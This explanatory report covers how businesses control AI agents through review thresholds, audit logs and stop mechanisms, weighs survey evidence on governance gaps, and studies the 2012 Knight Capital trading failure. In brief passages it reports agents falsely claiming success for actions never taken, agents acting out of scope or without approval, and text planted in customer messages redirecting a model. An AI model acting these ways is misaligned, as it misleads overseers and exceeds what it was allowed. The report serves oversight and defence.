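# AI agents in live business operations: review thresholds, logs, stop mechanisms and the standards for them

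## What these agents do and the three controls on them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses actions and carries them out through other systems. Companies have begun to use such agents in live operations, with real customers, stock and money rather than in a test. A retailer's agent might read the day's sales, decide that an item is selling too slowly and lower its price in the price list. Another might reorder stock, fill a gap in a shift or refund a customer. The company that builds and sells the agent is the provider, and the company that uses it in its own business is the deployer.

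Deployers have three main controls over an agent. A review threshold determines which actions a person must approve before the agent may take them, based on the action's value, risk or type. An audit log is a lasting record of what the agent did, on what information, under which rule and with whose approval. A stop mechanism is any way to pause a running agent, withdraw its access or shut it down.

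### How an agent differs from a chatbot and from older automation

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* classes a program as an agent when a language model controls the work by picking the next step, choosing the tools for it and recognising when the job is complete. A program that uses a model only to answer a question or label a message is not an agent.

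Older automated systems also act without a person, but they follow fixed rules or a statistical model and do not choose their own steps. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer and competition law, makes this contrast in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), saying that agents "sense", "decide" and "act", while traditional automation follows predefined rules. A rule-based refund system might pay whenever an order is less than 30 days old and the item is on a list, whereas an agent can read a complaint, look up the delivery and weigh both against the returns policy. OpenAI gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, because it involves judgement and exceptions, but adds that a deterministic system may be enough where fixed rules would do. The drawback of an agent's flexibility is that nobody has written down in advance what it will do with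 a given complaint.

In an agent, a program runs the model in a loop. The program gives the model the request and a list of tools. The model's output names a tool and the values to use, and the program runs that tool and returns the result to the model. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of turns. Some tools only fetch data, and the ones that need controlling are those that change something in the outside world.

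An invented online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent can read orders, delivery records and the returns policy, and it can send money through the payment system. It pays refunds of up to $100 on its own and holds larger ones for an employee to review. The shop records each decision, and a supervisor can suspend the agent. This example is close to real practice. The CMA reported in March 2026 that businesses were using agents to process refunds, mostly in limited settings where the agent often hands a case to a person.

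### Five levels of autonomy

How much the shop's staff have to do with each refund is a design choice. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that remains for the user. At the shop they would look like this:

1. **Operator.** The employee handles the claim and calls on the agent for help, for instance to summarise the order history.
2. **Collaborator.** The employee and the agent divide the work, and the employee can take over the agent's part at any time.
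3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks the employee for advice. The employee can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
4. **Approver.** The agent works alone and turns to the employee only when it cannot continue or when a consequential action needs a signature.
5. **Observer.** The agent makes every decision. The employee can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

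A very capable agent can sit at a low level if it has to ask before each step. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes another scale, based on the range of tasks a system can automate, and notes that most agents are not fully autonomous. The scale based on the user's role is more useful for studying controls because each level defines what a person can still do. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses this scale to sort companies' internal agents by risk.

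The scale fits a business agent imperfectly. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the request. At a refund desk that is the customer, who shouldn't approve the payment, so the approver has to be someone on the deployer's staff. The shop's agent also works at two levels. It is at level 4 overall, but for refunds of $100 or less the staff are effectively observers. A company could therefore truthfully describe its agent as subject to human approval even if a person sees only a small share of its actions.

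Levels can also be based on the agent's tools. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that help run networks and IT systems, defines each level by what the agent may read, what it may change and which checks it cannot bypass. It separates the authority to draft a change from the authority to apply it. The refund agent could likewise prepare a refund of any size but have access to the payment system only for small ones. In network and IT operations, the survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less complete evidence for agents that carry out changes.

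### Review before the act, after it, and on a warning sign

When the refund agent proposes to pay $140, the surrounding program has to halt. In the usual arrangement, described in OpenAI's developer documentation, the model can still decide that an action is needed, but the run pauses until a person approves or rejects it. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a platform for chain businesses where such a task enters a "pending approval" state and stays there even if the system restarts.

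A sum of money is the simplest threshold, though a deployer can use others. OpenAI's guide recommends rating each tool by whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Pan and Hou calculate a score for each task:

*R = 0.35a + 0.25n + 0.25c + 0.15f*

Here *a* is the severity of the operation (0 for reading, 0.3 for a single change, 0.7 for a batch of changes), *n* is the number of affected records on a scale from 0 to 1, *c* is 1 if the task crosses a boundary, such as the one between two brands, and *f* is the recent failure rate of similar tasks. A single refund scores 0.105 plus whatever *n* and *f* add. A very large batch of refunds across two brands scores at least 0.745, which is above both cut-offs, 0.25 and 0.60. The weights are based on only 120 expert-labelled tasks. The formula has no term for money,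 so a $5,000 refund scores no higher than a $5 one, and a shop would have to add that term itself.

Reviewing actions before they happen catches large single mistakes but misses those below the threshold, however many there are. If the refund agent misreads the returns policy and wrongly pays $60 on each of 300 claims, the shop loses $18,000 without an employee reviewing any of the refunds. The shop could lower the threshold, but each held refund takes staff time, and people who approve refunds all day tend to stop checking them. Feng and colleagues list this "rubber stamping" among the open problems of level 4.

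A person reviews the small refunds after the agent has paid them. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a refund agent much like the invented one and advises that someone with appropriate experience regularly review its exchanges with customers, checking time limits and amounts in particular. Under the guidance, a business is responsible for its agent's conduct just as it is for an employee's. A larger sample makes the review more likely to catch errors. If 5% of small refunds are wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 92% chance of including at least one error; if 1% are wrong, the chance is about 40%.

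The remaining variant is escalation, in which a warning sign brings in a person regardless of the amount. OpenAI's guide suggests handing over after repeated failures, such as when the agent still cannot tell what a customer wants after several attempts. On Pan and Hou's platform, a task that starts as a simple query gets closer scrutiny if it then turns to a tool that changes records, and the agent doing the work cannot lower the scrutiny again. The shop might escalate when the number of refunds per hour reaches twice its usual level. If the shop were counting refunds, this would probably expose the run of $60 refunds.

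### Hard limits and instructions in the prompt

The shop can write its $100 rule into the prompt, which is the model's written instructions, or it can have separate software check every payment request and refuse or hold those above $100. Only the separate check is a hard limit, meaning one that other software enforces and the agent cannot change.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells such checks. Its *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for them on the grounds that a model cannot enforce its own constraints, because its output is unpredictable and text planted in a customer's message can redirect it. Pan and Hou reach the same view from their own product. Both sources have an interest in this view, but the reasoning holds up without them, because a model that can misread the returns policy can also misread the sentence about $100.

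A hard limit blocks an action instead of holding it for an employee to review, as a review threshold does. In AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, the sample rule permits a user named "refund-agent" to process refunds of less than $500. The software blocks whatever no rule permits, so it refuses a $600 refund. The shop might well want both controls, holding refunds above $100 for review and refusing those above $1,000.

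Hard limits have gaps too. AWS states that its software checks every action that goes through its gateway, so the shop must make sure the agent has no other route to the payment system. The model supplies the refund amount, and a rule can check that $60 is under a $100 limit but not that the customer is owed $60. AWS also designed its rule language without memory of earlier requests, to make the rules fast and easy to verify. Such a rule therefore seems able to check only one refund at a time, so a cap on the day's total would need a counter somewhere else.

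### What a usable log entry contains

Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, a copy of a security control from the US standards agency NIST, requires a record of any computer event to establish its type, time, location, source and outcome, and the identity of those involved. It does not require the grounds for an agent's decision. A working draft at the IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet, proposes that the record link intent (what someone wanted), delegation (who passed the task to the agent), authorization (what allowed the action) and execution (what then happened).

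An entry for the refund agent might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry and time | No. 20418, 3 March 2026, 14:02:11 |
| Agent | Refund agent, version 12 |
| Request | Customer 5527 reports a cracked blender and asks for a full refund |
| Information read | Order 48213: $140, delivered 24 February; customer's photo; returns policy of 1 January |
| Rule applied | Damaged goods: full refund within 30 days; above $100, hold for approval |
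| Action proposed | Refund $140 to the original card |
| Approval | M. Osei, shift supervisor, 14:19:40 |
| Outcome | Payment system confirms refund R-9917, $140, 14:19:42 |

The outcome line should come from the payment system. The consultancy Bain warns that agents sometimes report success for actions they never took, and advises checking their reports against the systems they touched. Two further IETF drafts deal with tampering. *AGTP-LOG* (2026) would have the platform sign each entry so that an agent cannot forge its own record. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes linking the entries cryptographically so that later alterations can be detected, and offers the format as a way to meet the EU AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems. None of these drafts is a finished standard.

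A log helps employees trace errors after they happen but does not prevent them. If each entry records the rule the agent applied, an employee can filter by that rule and find all 300 refunds based on the same misreading. Somebody would have to reopen every claim if the log recorded only amounts and times. Even a complete log will not show that a refund was wrong if the agent relied on an incorrect delivery date from the courier.

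### Stopping an agent and undoing what it did

The shop can stop its agents in several ways. An employee can pause one task, such as the $140 refund, while other refunds go through. A supervisor can withdraw an agent's access to the payment system, so that it can still answer customers but cannot pay them. AWS lists emergency shutdowns among the uses of a "forbid" rule, which overrides every permission. The shop can also shut down all its agents at once, which makes sense if it cannot tell which of them is at fault. Customers then need another way to get help, and Bain recommends falling back to a simpler rule-based mode or to people.

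All of these prevent further actions. Rollback means undoing actions already taken, and it may not be possible. If the agent starts paying one wrong $60 refund a minute at nine o'clock and the supervisor suspends it at noon, 180 refunds totaling $10,800 will already have gone out, even if the stop works perfectly. The shop could restore yesterday's price list in moments, but it would probably have to ask customers to return money that had reached their cards. If the shop had released small refunds once an hour instead of immediately, up to an hour's worth of payments would not yet have gone out when the supervisor suspended the agent.

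An agent stopped after sending a refund but before marking the order as refunded may send the money again when it restarts. Pan and Hou's platform guards against this by giving each task a key and checking new requests for duplicates.

Most of the loss in the example comes from the three hours before anyone acted. Bain says that no supervisor can review thousands of actions a day and that a kill switch is useless without signals for when to use it. An automatic cut-off at $2,000 of refunds an hour would have tripped by the 34th wrong payment, just over half an hour in. Bain also insists on testing, and calls an untested stop-and-rollback "at best" a hope.

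The same questions apply to a trading firm, a supermarket or a software company that lets an agent or an older automated system act on its behalf:

- Who approves an action, and above what threshold?
- What does the log record, and does the record come from the agent or from the systems it touched?
- Who can stop the agent, and does that person have the access to do it?
- How much time passes between the first wrong action and the stop, and how much of what happened in between can the company undo?

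## What surveys and product reviews show about the gap

Consultancies and software companies have surveyed businesses about AI agents many times since mid-2025, and most of their reports conclude that businesses are deploying agents faster than they are adding controls. The surveys provide reasonable evidence that many companies use agents without controls they consider adequate. The evidence that deployment is outpacing controls is much weaker, because none of the surveys tracks the same companies over time to establish which they introduce first.

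Much of the argument relies on four surveys: Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), the survey used in VentureBeat's *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* (2026), and an IBM survey reported in Fierce Network's *AI governance gap widens as enterprises race to deploy agentic AI*.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | On deployment | On control |
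|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 3,235 leaders at director level or above in 24 countries, August–September 2025 | 23% use agents at least moderately; 74% expect to within two years | 21% have a mature model for governing agents |
| IBM, in Fierce Network | 2,000 senior technology leaders, survey date not given | 70% say teams deploy AI faster than IT can track it | 77% say AI adoption outpaces governance |
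| Grant Thornton | 950 senior leaders in ten industries, February–March 2026 | Nearly three in four give agents access to data and processes, pilots included | 20% have a tested plan for AI failures |
| VentureBeat | 157 respondents at companies with 100 or more employees, June 2026 | 66% allow some releases without human review or are building towards it | 5% fully trust the automated tests |

### A forecast set against the present

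In Deloitte's survey, about as many companies made real use of agents (23%) as claimed mature governance of them (21%). Deloitte pairs the 21% with a forecast that 74% will make such use of agents, under the heading that agents are scaling faster than the guardrails. That gap will appear only if use grows as expected and the share with mature governance stays the same.

Neither is certain. Executives' forecasts about AI can be far off. According to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the share of respondents who expected AI to shrink their workforce was about double the share who reported a decline a year later. Governance was also already improving in Deloitte's data, with about 30% of respondents calling their company highly prepared on risk and governance, six percentage points more than the year before.

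The similar totals do not show that the same companies have both agents and governance. If a share *a* of companies uses agents and a share *g* has mature governance, the share *u* that uses agents without mature governance can lie anywhere in this range:

*a − g ≤ u ≤ a*

With Deloitte's numbers, *u*, the share of companies that use agents seriously without governing them well, is between 2% and 23%. The totals are consistent with nearly every company that uses agents seriously also governing them well (2%), or with none doing so (23%).

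Respondents also rated themselves as "mature". In a later article, Deloitte gives examples of the capabilities it has in mind: clear boundaries between decisions an agent may make alone and those that need approval, real-time monitoring, and audit trails. These overlap heavily with review thresholds and logs, but a company could lack one of them and have the others, and the 21% figure doesn't show which ones each company has. Deloitte also didn't set out to sample ordinary companies. The method note in the web version of its *The State of AI in the Enterprise* describes the organisations as "on the leading edge of AI".

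Deloitte's newer survey, *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), avoids the problem of overlap because every company in it was at least piloting agents. Of the 501 US leaders who answered between April and June 2026, 39% rated their organisation prepared or highly prepared on risk, security and governance. About six in ten companies were therefore trying or using agents without feeling ready to control them. Some of those were probably running small trials, since only 15% had scaled up coordinated use of several agents across departments. The rise from 21% in the earlier survey to 39% does not show a trend, because the questions and samples differ.

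### What a tested plan shows

In a survey by Grant Thornton, an accounting and advisory firm, 20% of companies said they had tested their plan for an AI failure. Grant Thornton's *Technology industry* (2026) provides a fairer comparison for that figure than the usual one: 38% of companies across industries are scaling agents or have fully integrated them. The usual comparison, nearly three in four, includes pilots.

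Here the same calculation does show a gap. Even if every company with a tested plan were among the 38% scaling or running agents, 18% of all companies would be doing so without one. That is nearly half of the companies at that stage, and the true share could be higher. If both percentages describe the whole sample, this seems the best evidence in the surveys that controls lag behind deployment, though it covers only one control. Grant Thornton's *A widening ‘AI proof gap’ is emerging* notes that companies usually have incident playbooks but haven't adapted them for AI, so a company without a tested AI plan might still be able to shut an agent down.

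The survey also found that only 5% of respondents let agents carry out high-stakes decisions without human review, and that 60% limit them to automating moderate-risk tasks. Most companies thus appear to apply some kind of review threshold, but where they set it is unknown. A run of wrong $60 refunds, for example, would probably count as moderate risk.

Answers to the survey varied widely by job. Among chief operating officers, 54% worried about regulatory and compliance uncertainty around agents, compared with 20% of chief information and technology officers. Of the technology chiefs, 39% called the workforce fully ready for AI, compared with 7% of the operating chiefs. Grant Thornton states that the results are self-reported perceptions, not an audit, and do not establish causation. The survey covered ten industries, but not retail.

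### Asking people whether control is behind

In an IBM survey, 77% of technology leaders agreed that AI adoption was outpacing governance. This is the opinion of people who answer for systems that other departments start, and two-thirds of them said they were responsible for outcomes in systems they did not fully control. The survey also found that 70% thought teams were deploying AI faster than IT could track it. This finding is more informative because it suggests how controls fall behind. For example, a sales department can start using an agent before anyone responsible for logs or access knows about it.

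A larger survey has since produced a similar result. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reported that over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own. The 87% in the title is hard to interpret because a careful company with good approval procedures might say its controls need to work better when a careless one would not.

VentureBeat's figures on releasing changes to live systems come from a survey of 157 people about reliability and testing. The sample size is sometimes given as 573, but VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* explains that this is the total for five separate surveys. A random sample of 157 would have a margin of error of about seven points either way on the 66% figure. This sample was self-selected, so that margin understates the uncertainty, and VentureBeat itself calls the findings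 "directional, not precise".

Only about half of the 66% already allowed release without human review, and only for low-risk agents, according to VentureBeat. The rest were building towards it. The contrast with the 5% is less alarming than it first looks, because a company can sensibly release a minor change based on a test it does not fully trust. The question also concerns changes to software, such as a new version of an agent, rather than the refunds or prices the agent handles.

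The 66% is out of date. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) reports 75% for July and 56% for August, the latter among organisations that deploy autonomous agents. Plumb attributes the fall to growing hesitancy, but a 19-point change in one month could just as easily come from a different set of respondents.

### Evidence that controls are growing too

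KPMG, another consultancy, surveys US business leaders every quarter, and its results are the closest thing to a measurement of how fast agents and their controls are spreading. *As AI Agents Scale Across the Enterprise, Who Is Accountable* (2026) reports that 54% of organisations were actively deploying agents in the first quarter of 2026, up from 12% in 2024. The share requiring a person to validate agents' outputs rose from 22% to 63% over the year to that quarter. On these numbers, human validation, the main control, grew roughly in step with deployment.

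The deployment figures are erratic, though. KPMG (2026) put the share of organisations that "have deployed agents" at 26% in the last quarter of 2025. It is hard to believe that the share doubled in the next three months, and the change of wording to "actively deploying" may account for some of the increase. A rule that someone must validate outputs also doesn't show how carefully they do it. Measured behaviour, such as that of people using coding agents, is better evidence of this than a questionnaire.

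Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026) reports on a survey by OneTrust, which sells software for AI governance. In it, 47% of respondents said their organisation encourages the use of agents with defined governance and controls in place, and 40% said it encourages them while the controls are still developing. Among respondents whose organisation encourages agents, a little under half therefore said that the controls were unfinished at the time of the survey.

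The same respondents said governance and review slowed, paused or complicated agent projects more often than any other AI work. So controls do hold back deployment in many companies, perhaps including some that deployed other agents early. Nearly half reported that an AI system or agent had taken an unapproved action at least once in the past year.

Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, found even more human involvement in its survey of 919 leaders. They reported that people verify 69% of agents' decisions and that only 13% of organisations rely exclusively on fully autonomous agents. The 69% figure is somewhat doubtful, because an executive without a log of decisions and approvals could only guess at it.

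### Percentages on missing logs and stop mechanisms

Articles about agents often state that some large share of companies cannot produce a log or stop an agent. One such set of figures leads back to a questionnaire. Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for the security company Cequence, and Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports the results:

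- Just over 46% could not easily produce a complete audit trail of a particular agent's activity over the previous 30 days.
- 32.2% could detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes by automated means, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work.
- 47% had no reliable inventory of their agents.

Because of the word "easily" in the first result, the 46% would include both a company that could assemble the record in two days from four systems and one that had kept no record at all. The second result relates more directly to damage. The invented shop would have lost $600 instead of $10,800 if it had contained its faulty refund agent within ten minutes.

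Over half of the 65% in the headline consists of near-misses that companies caught before any material harm, so the figure is weaker than it sounds. Global Security Mag's *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned* carries the press release, in which a Cequence founder calls the problem "the exact blind spot Cequence is built to close". Surveys in this field usually come from companies that sell related products or services. IBM, OneTrust and Dynatrace sell software, and Deloitte, KPMG and Grant Thornton sell advice. This commercial interest influences which questions a company asks and which percentage it puts in the headline, though it doesn't make the answers false.

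Other figures are published without a clear source. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026) states that 35% of security leaders cannot shut down a rogue agent, but it doesn't describe the sample or give the survey question, so readers can't judge how reliable the figure is.

Companies can also overrate their own controls. In the Cequence survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, yet only 32.7% gave agents the minimum access required for the task. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a survey that Token Security commissioned, most enterprises reported strong visibility into their agents, but unapproved AI use was widespread and security incidents were frequent. If Deloitte's respondents also overrated their controls, its 21% figure may be too high.

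The evidence for retail is thin. *Retailers tamp down shadow AI but struggle to oversee agentic sprawl* (Geller, 2026) describes research by the security company Netskope, which found that retailers were rapidly increasing their use of agents and had trouble seeing what the agents did. Retailers had made progress in curbing employees' use of unapproved AI tools. Netskope, too, sells products for monitoring such use.

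### What 30 agent products document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined products instead of surveying managers. The researchers started with 95 candidates, which they found with AI research tools and checked against existing lists. To qualify, a product had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal over several steps, make changes in outside systems and adapt to new tasks. It also had to be important by some measure, such as heavy search interest or a developer worth at least $1 billion. It had to be publicly available, usable without programming and suited to general tasks.

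Thirty products met these conditions at the end of 2025. Twelve were chat products with tools, five were agents that operate a web browser or a device, and 13 were enterprise platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, on which companies build agents for their own work.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, 1,350 in all, from public documents, websites and demonstrations. Each researcher handled the same fields for every product, and at least one colleague checked every entry. The researchers did not test how the agents behaved. The providers had four weeks to send corrections, and four of the 30 made substantive comments.

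The researchers found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products. Four others run autonomously and have no documented stop: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some enterprise platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. A shop using such a platform would have to halt all its refunds to hold a suspicious one.

Records of activity vary just as much. Ten products show a detailed trace of the agent's actions and reasoning. Twelve offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a usage limit. For many enterprise agents, Staufer and colleagues could not determine from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs, which a deployer would need at a minimum for an audit log.

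Some coding tools request approval before they edit files or run commands, and some browser agents request it only at risky steps such as logging in or paying. Five products have a mode that lets the user watch critical actions as they happen.

The widest gaps concern safety. The Index has eight safety fields, such as guardrails, evaluations and outside testing, for each of the 30 products, or 240 entries in total. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries (56%). The share was 66% for enterprise platforms and 44% for chat products, so the products most likely to run a company's internal processes are also the least documented. No internal safety results were available for 25 of the 30 products.

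Enterprise providers tend to publish compliance certificates instead, such as those for SOC 2, a standard for how a company protects its customers' data. These certificates are useful to buyers but provide little evidence of whether an agent will apply a returns policy correctly.

An undocumented control may still exist. The Index uses "None found" where the researchers saw no public information and "None" only where they confirmed that the feature was absent. A provider might describe its stop button in a manual for paying customers, or in an administrator's screen that outsiders never see. IBM, for example, advises companies in its governance report not to deploy any agent that isn't "registered, owned, observable and stoppable", and it would be surprising if its own platform failed that test. Even so, a buyer who cannot find out how an agent stops has trouble comparing products or planning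 for a failure.

The Index does not establish how fast the stop works in any of the 20 products that document one, or whether it interrupts an action already under way.

### Why enterprise platforms leave guardrails to the deployer

Consumer agents tend to come with built-in restrictions. Platforms for building agents, such as Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit, generally offer optional guardrails that the customer has to set up. The documentation for seven of the 13 enterprise products describes such options but doesn't mention sandboxing, the practice of running an agent in an isolated environment to limit the damage it can do elsewhere.

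The purpose of the platforms partly explains this. A provider can't know whether a particular shop wants a person to approve refunds above $100, or which employee should do it. The provider can supply an approval step, but the shop has to decide where to put it.

HubSpot, which sells software for managing customers, lets businesses create Breeze agents by filling in a template that requires approval for actions by default. But during ordinary setup, a business can also set an agent to start automatically when data changes, and that agent can then work in the background without anyone's approval. On the five-level scale of Feng and colleagues, the person designing the agent works with it at levels 1 to 3, but the finished agent can run at level 5, where people only observe.

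Staufer and colleagues call the resulting agent a joint product of the platform and the business. Neither side fully sees what the other contributed, because the platform provider cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect the model. If the agent issued a wrong refund, the provider could blame the business for never switching on an approval step, and the business could blame the model for misreading its policy.

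The division also limits what readers can learn from the Index about live operations. A company using a platform with no documented stop might have its own way to cut the agent off from the payment system. Another might have an excellent stop mechanism but no employee assigned to use it. The Index excludes specialised agents and those that companies build only for themselves, such as a large retailer's own pricing agent.

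### How many companies use agents

All these claims of a race concern a minority of businesses. The US Census Bureau, which surveys American firms of all sizes, found that about 18% used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. These figures cover AI of any kind, so the share with an agent that can change a price or send a payment must be smaller.

Large companies are scaling agents faster. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The two survey series use different questions and samples, but together they suggest that the gap, where it exists, is mainly at large firms.

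Many of those firms restrict what their agents may do. Gartner (2025) found that 75% of the IT leaders it surveyed had piloted or deployed some form of agent, or were doing so, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous ones. Fortune (2025) reported a survey of 603 leaders by Harvard Business Review's research arm, in which 6% fully trusted agents to run core processes and 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks. Workato and AWS, which sell agent products, sponsored that survey, and the result is a little more credible because it does little to help their sales.

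Higher figures usually come from narrower samples. Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production* (2026) reports that 59.5% of 200 enterprise leaders were already running agents autonomously in live systems. But all the respondents came from organisations already exploring agents in engineering or cloud operations, and the research came from Caylent, a cloud services company that works in that field. A smaller share of agent builders reported deployment in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), an academic study. Of the 306 practitioners who answered its survey, 86 explicitly reported a system in production or in a pilot.

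Slow adoption is evidence against a general rush to use agents, and limiting them to routine work is a form of control. These findings are less reassuring about the companies that have gone furthest. Among companies above $1 billion, the share scaling agents grew by almost half in twelve months. The closest comparable series on their controls is KPMG's count of firms that say a person validates the output. Counting companies also doesn't measure how many actions their agents take, since one agent at a national retailer could change more prices in a morning than a thousand small shops do in a year.

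## Knight Capital in 2012 and the rules for automated trading

In securities trading, the law already requires limits, records and stop functions. US and EU regulators require firms to put automatic limits on the orders their software sends to an exchange, and EU firms must also be able to cancel those orders immediately. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software release sent unwanted orders to the market for about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, describes the failure in detail. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

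Knight's software split up orders and sent them out by fixed rules, so it was an automated system rather than an AI agent. The case shows what happens when software that acts faster than people can follow lacks limits, warnings and a stop procedure, but it is not evidence of how well a language model makes decisions.

### The server that the release missed

Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. A Knight router called SMARS received a customer's order (the "parent") and sent it to trading venues as one or more smaller "child" orders. In July 2012, Knight was adding code to the router so its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, which was due to open on 1 August.

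Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The new code reused a flag, a setting in each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had counted the shares traded so that it would stop when the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the count to another part of the router's software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

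Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of them. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it. On that server, the flag still switched on Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

### Warnings before the market opened

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of Knight staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the event by including them in its monitoring.

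The eighth server then processed 212 customer orders and sent child orders for each without stopping. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this to the router. As a result, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 1,500 a second. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

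Senior staff noticed at the opening that a large position was building in one of the firm's accounts. Their monitoring tool showed positions only after trades had happened, and it lagged when trading was heavy. It sent no alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly work out where the new ones were coming from.

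The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Returning to an earlier version is a common response to a bad release, but here the earlier version contained the fault, and new orders now set off Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

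### What each minute cost

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. On average, that comes to:

*$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute*

At this rate, each ten-minute delay in stopping the router cost about $102 million. Knight would have lost roughly that much, instead of $460 million, if it had disconnected the router ten minutes after the trouble began. These are rough estimates, because the SEC gives no minute-by-minute figures and the loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions. Losses probably grew faster in the later minutes, since the failed repair spread the fault to more servers.

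A hard limit could have stopped the orders much sooner than any person could. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not linked it to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of almost $2.5 million a second, so at that pace the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, which would be $140,000 on $2 million. The loss would have been higher than that because some orders would have got through before a block took effect, but it would still have been a tiny fraction of the $460 million Knight lost.

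### The rule that was already in force

The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. Brokers had to comply from July 2011, with some parts following in November of that year. The rule requires a broker with access to an exchange to have controls that prevent two kinds of order:

- orders that would take a customer or the firm itself past a preset credit or capital limit
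- erroneous orders, which the controls should recognise by their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones.

The broker must also keep a written description of its controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

Either kind of control would probably have contained Knight's fault if it had worked properly at the router. Knight checked orders at earlier stages, such as when they arrived from customers, but the router created new child orders after those checks. One price limit carried over to the child orders, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, as the 212 orders did.

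Knight's compliance department had nevertheless concluded that the firm satisfied the rule. It had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that the monitoring tool could not block an order. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC found that this did not certify that the firm's controls complied. The wording was a drafting error, and the chief executive believed the controls met the rule.

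Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected the system involved but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The firm already had an automatic stop for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. At its average rate of loss on 1 August, Knight lost that much about every 70 seconds, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger reason than the penalty to check their limits. Knight's failure shows that a firm can complete its reviews and sign its certificate but still have no working limit at the point where orders leave. It doesn't show that the rule had no effect elsewhere, because a broker whose limits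 caught a faulty program in time would have had no such loss for the SEC to investigate.

### What the EU requires

The EU's equivalent is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which lawyers call RTS 6. It supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, and applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. It did not exist in 2012 and would not have covered a US broker's trading at home, but several of its articles correspond to the gaps at Knight:

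| Article | Subject | The gap at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Annual self-assessment and validation | Reviews never considered a fault in the router |
| 11 | Management of material changes | Nobody checked the technician's work |
| 12 | Kill function | No procedure for when to disconnect |
| 15 | Pre-trade controls on order entry | The account limit could not block orders |
| 16 | Real-time monitoring | The monitoring tool sent no alerts |

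Under Article 12, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue it is connected to. This "kill function" does not reverse completed trades, and a router with Knight's fault would keep sending new orders unless somebody also disconnected it.

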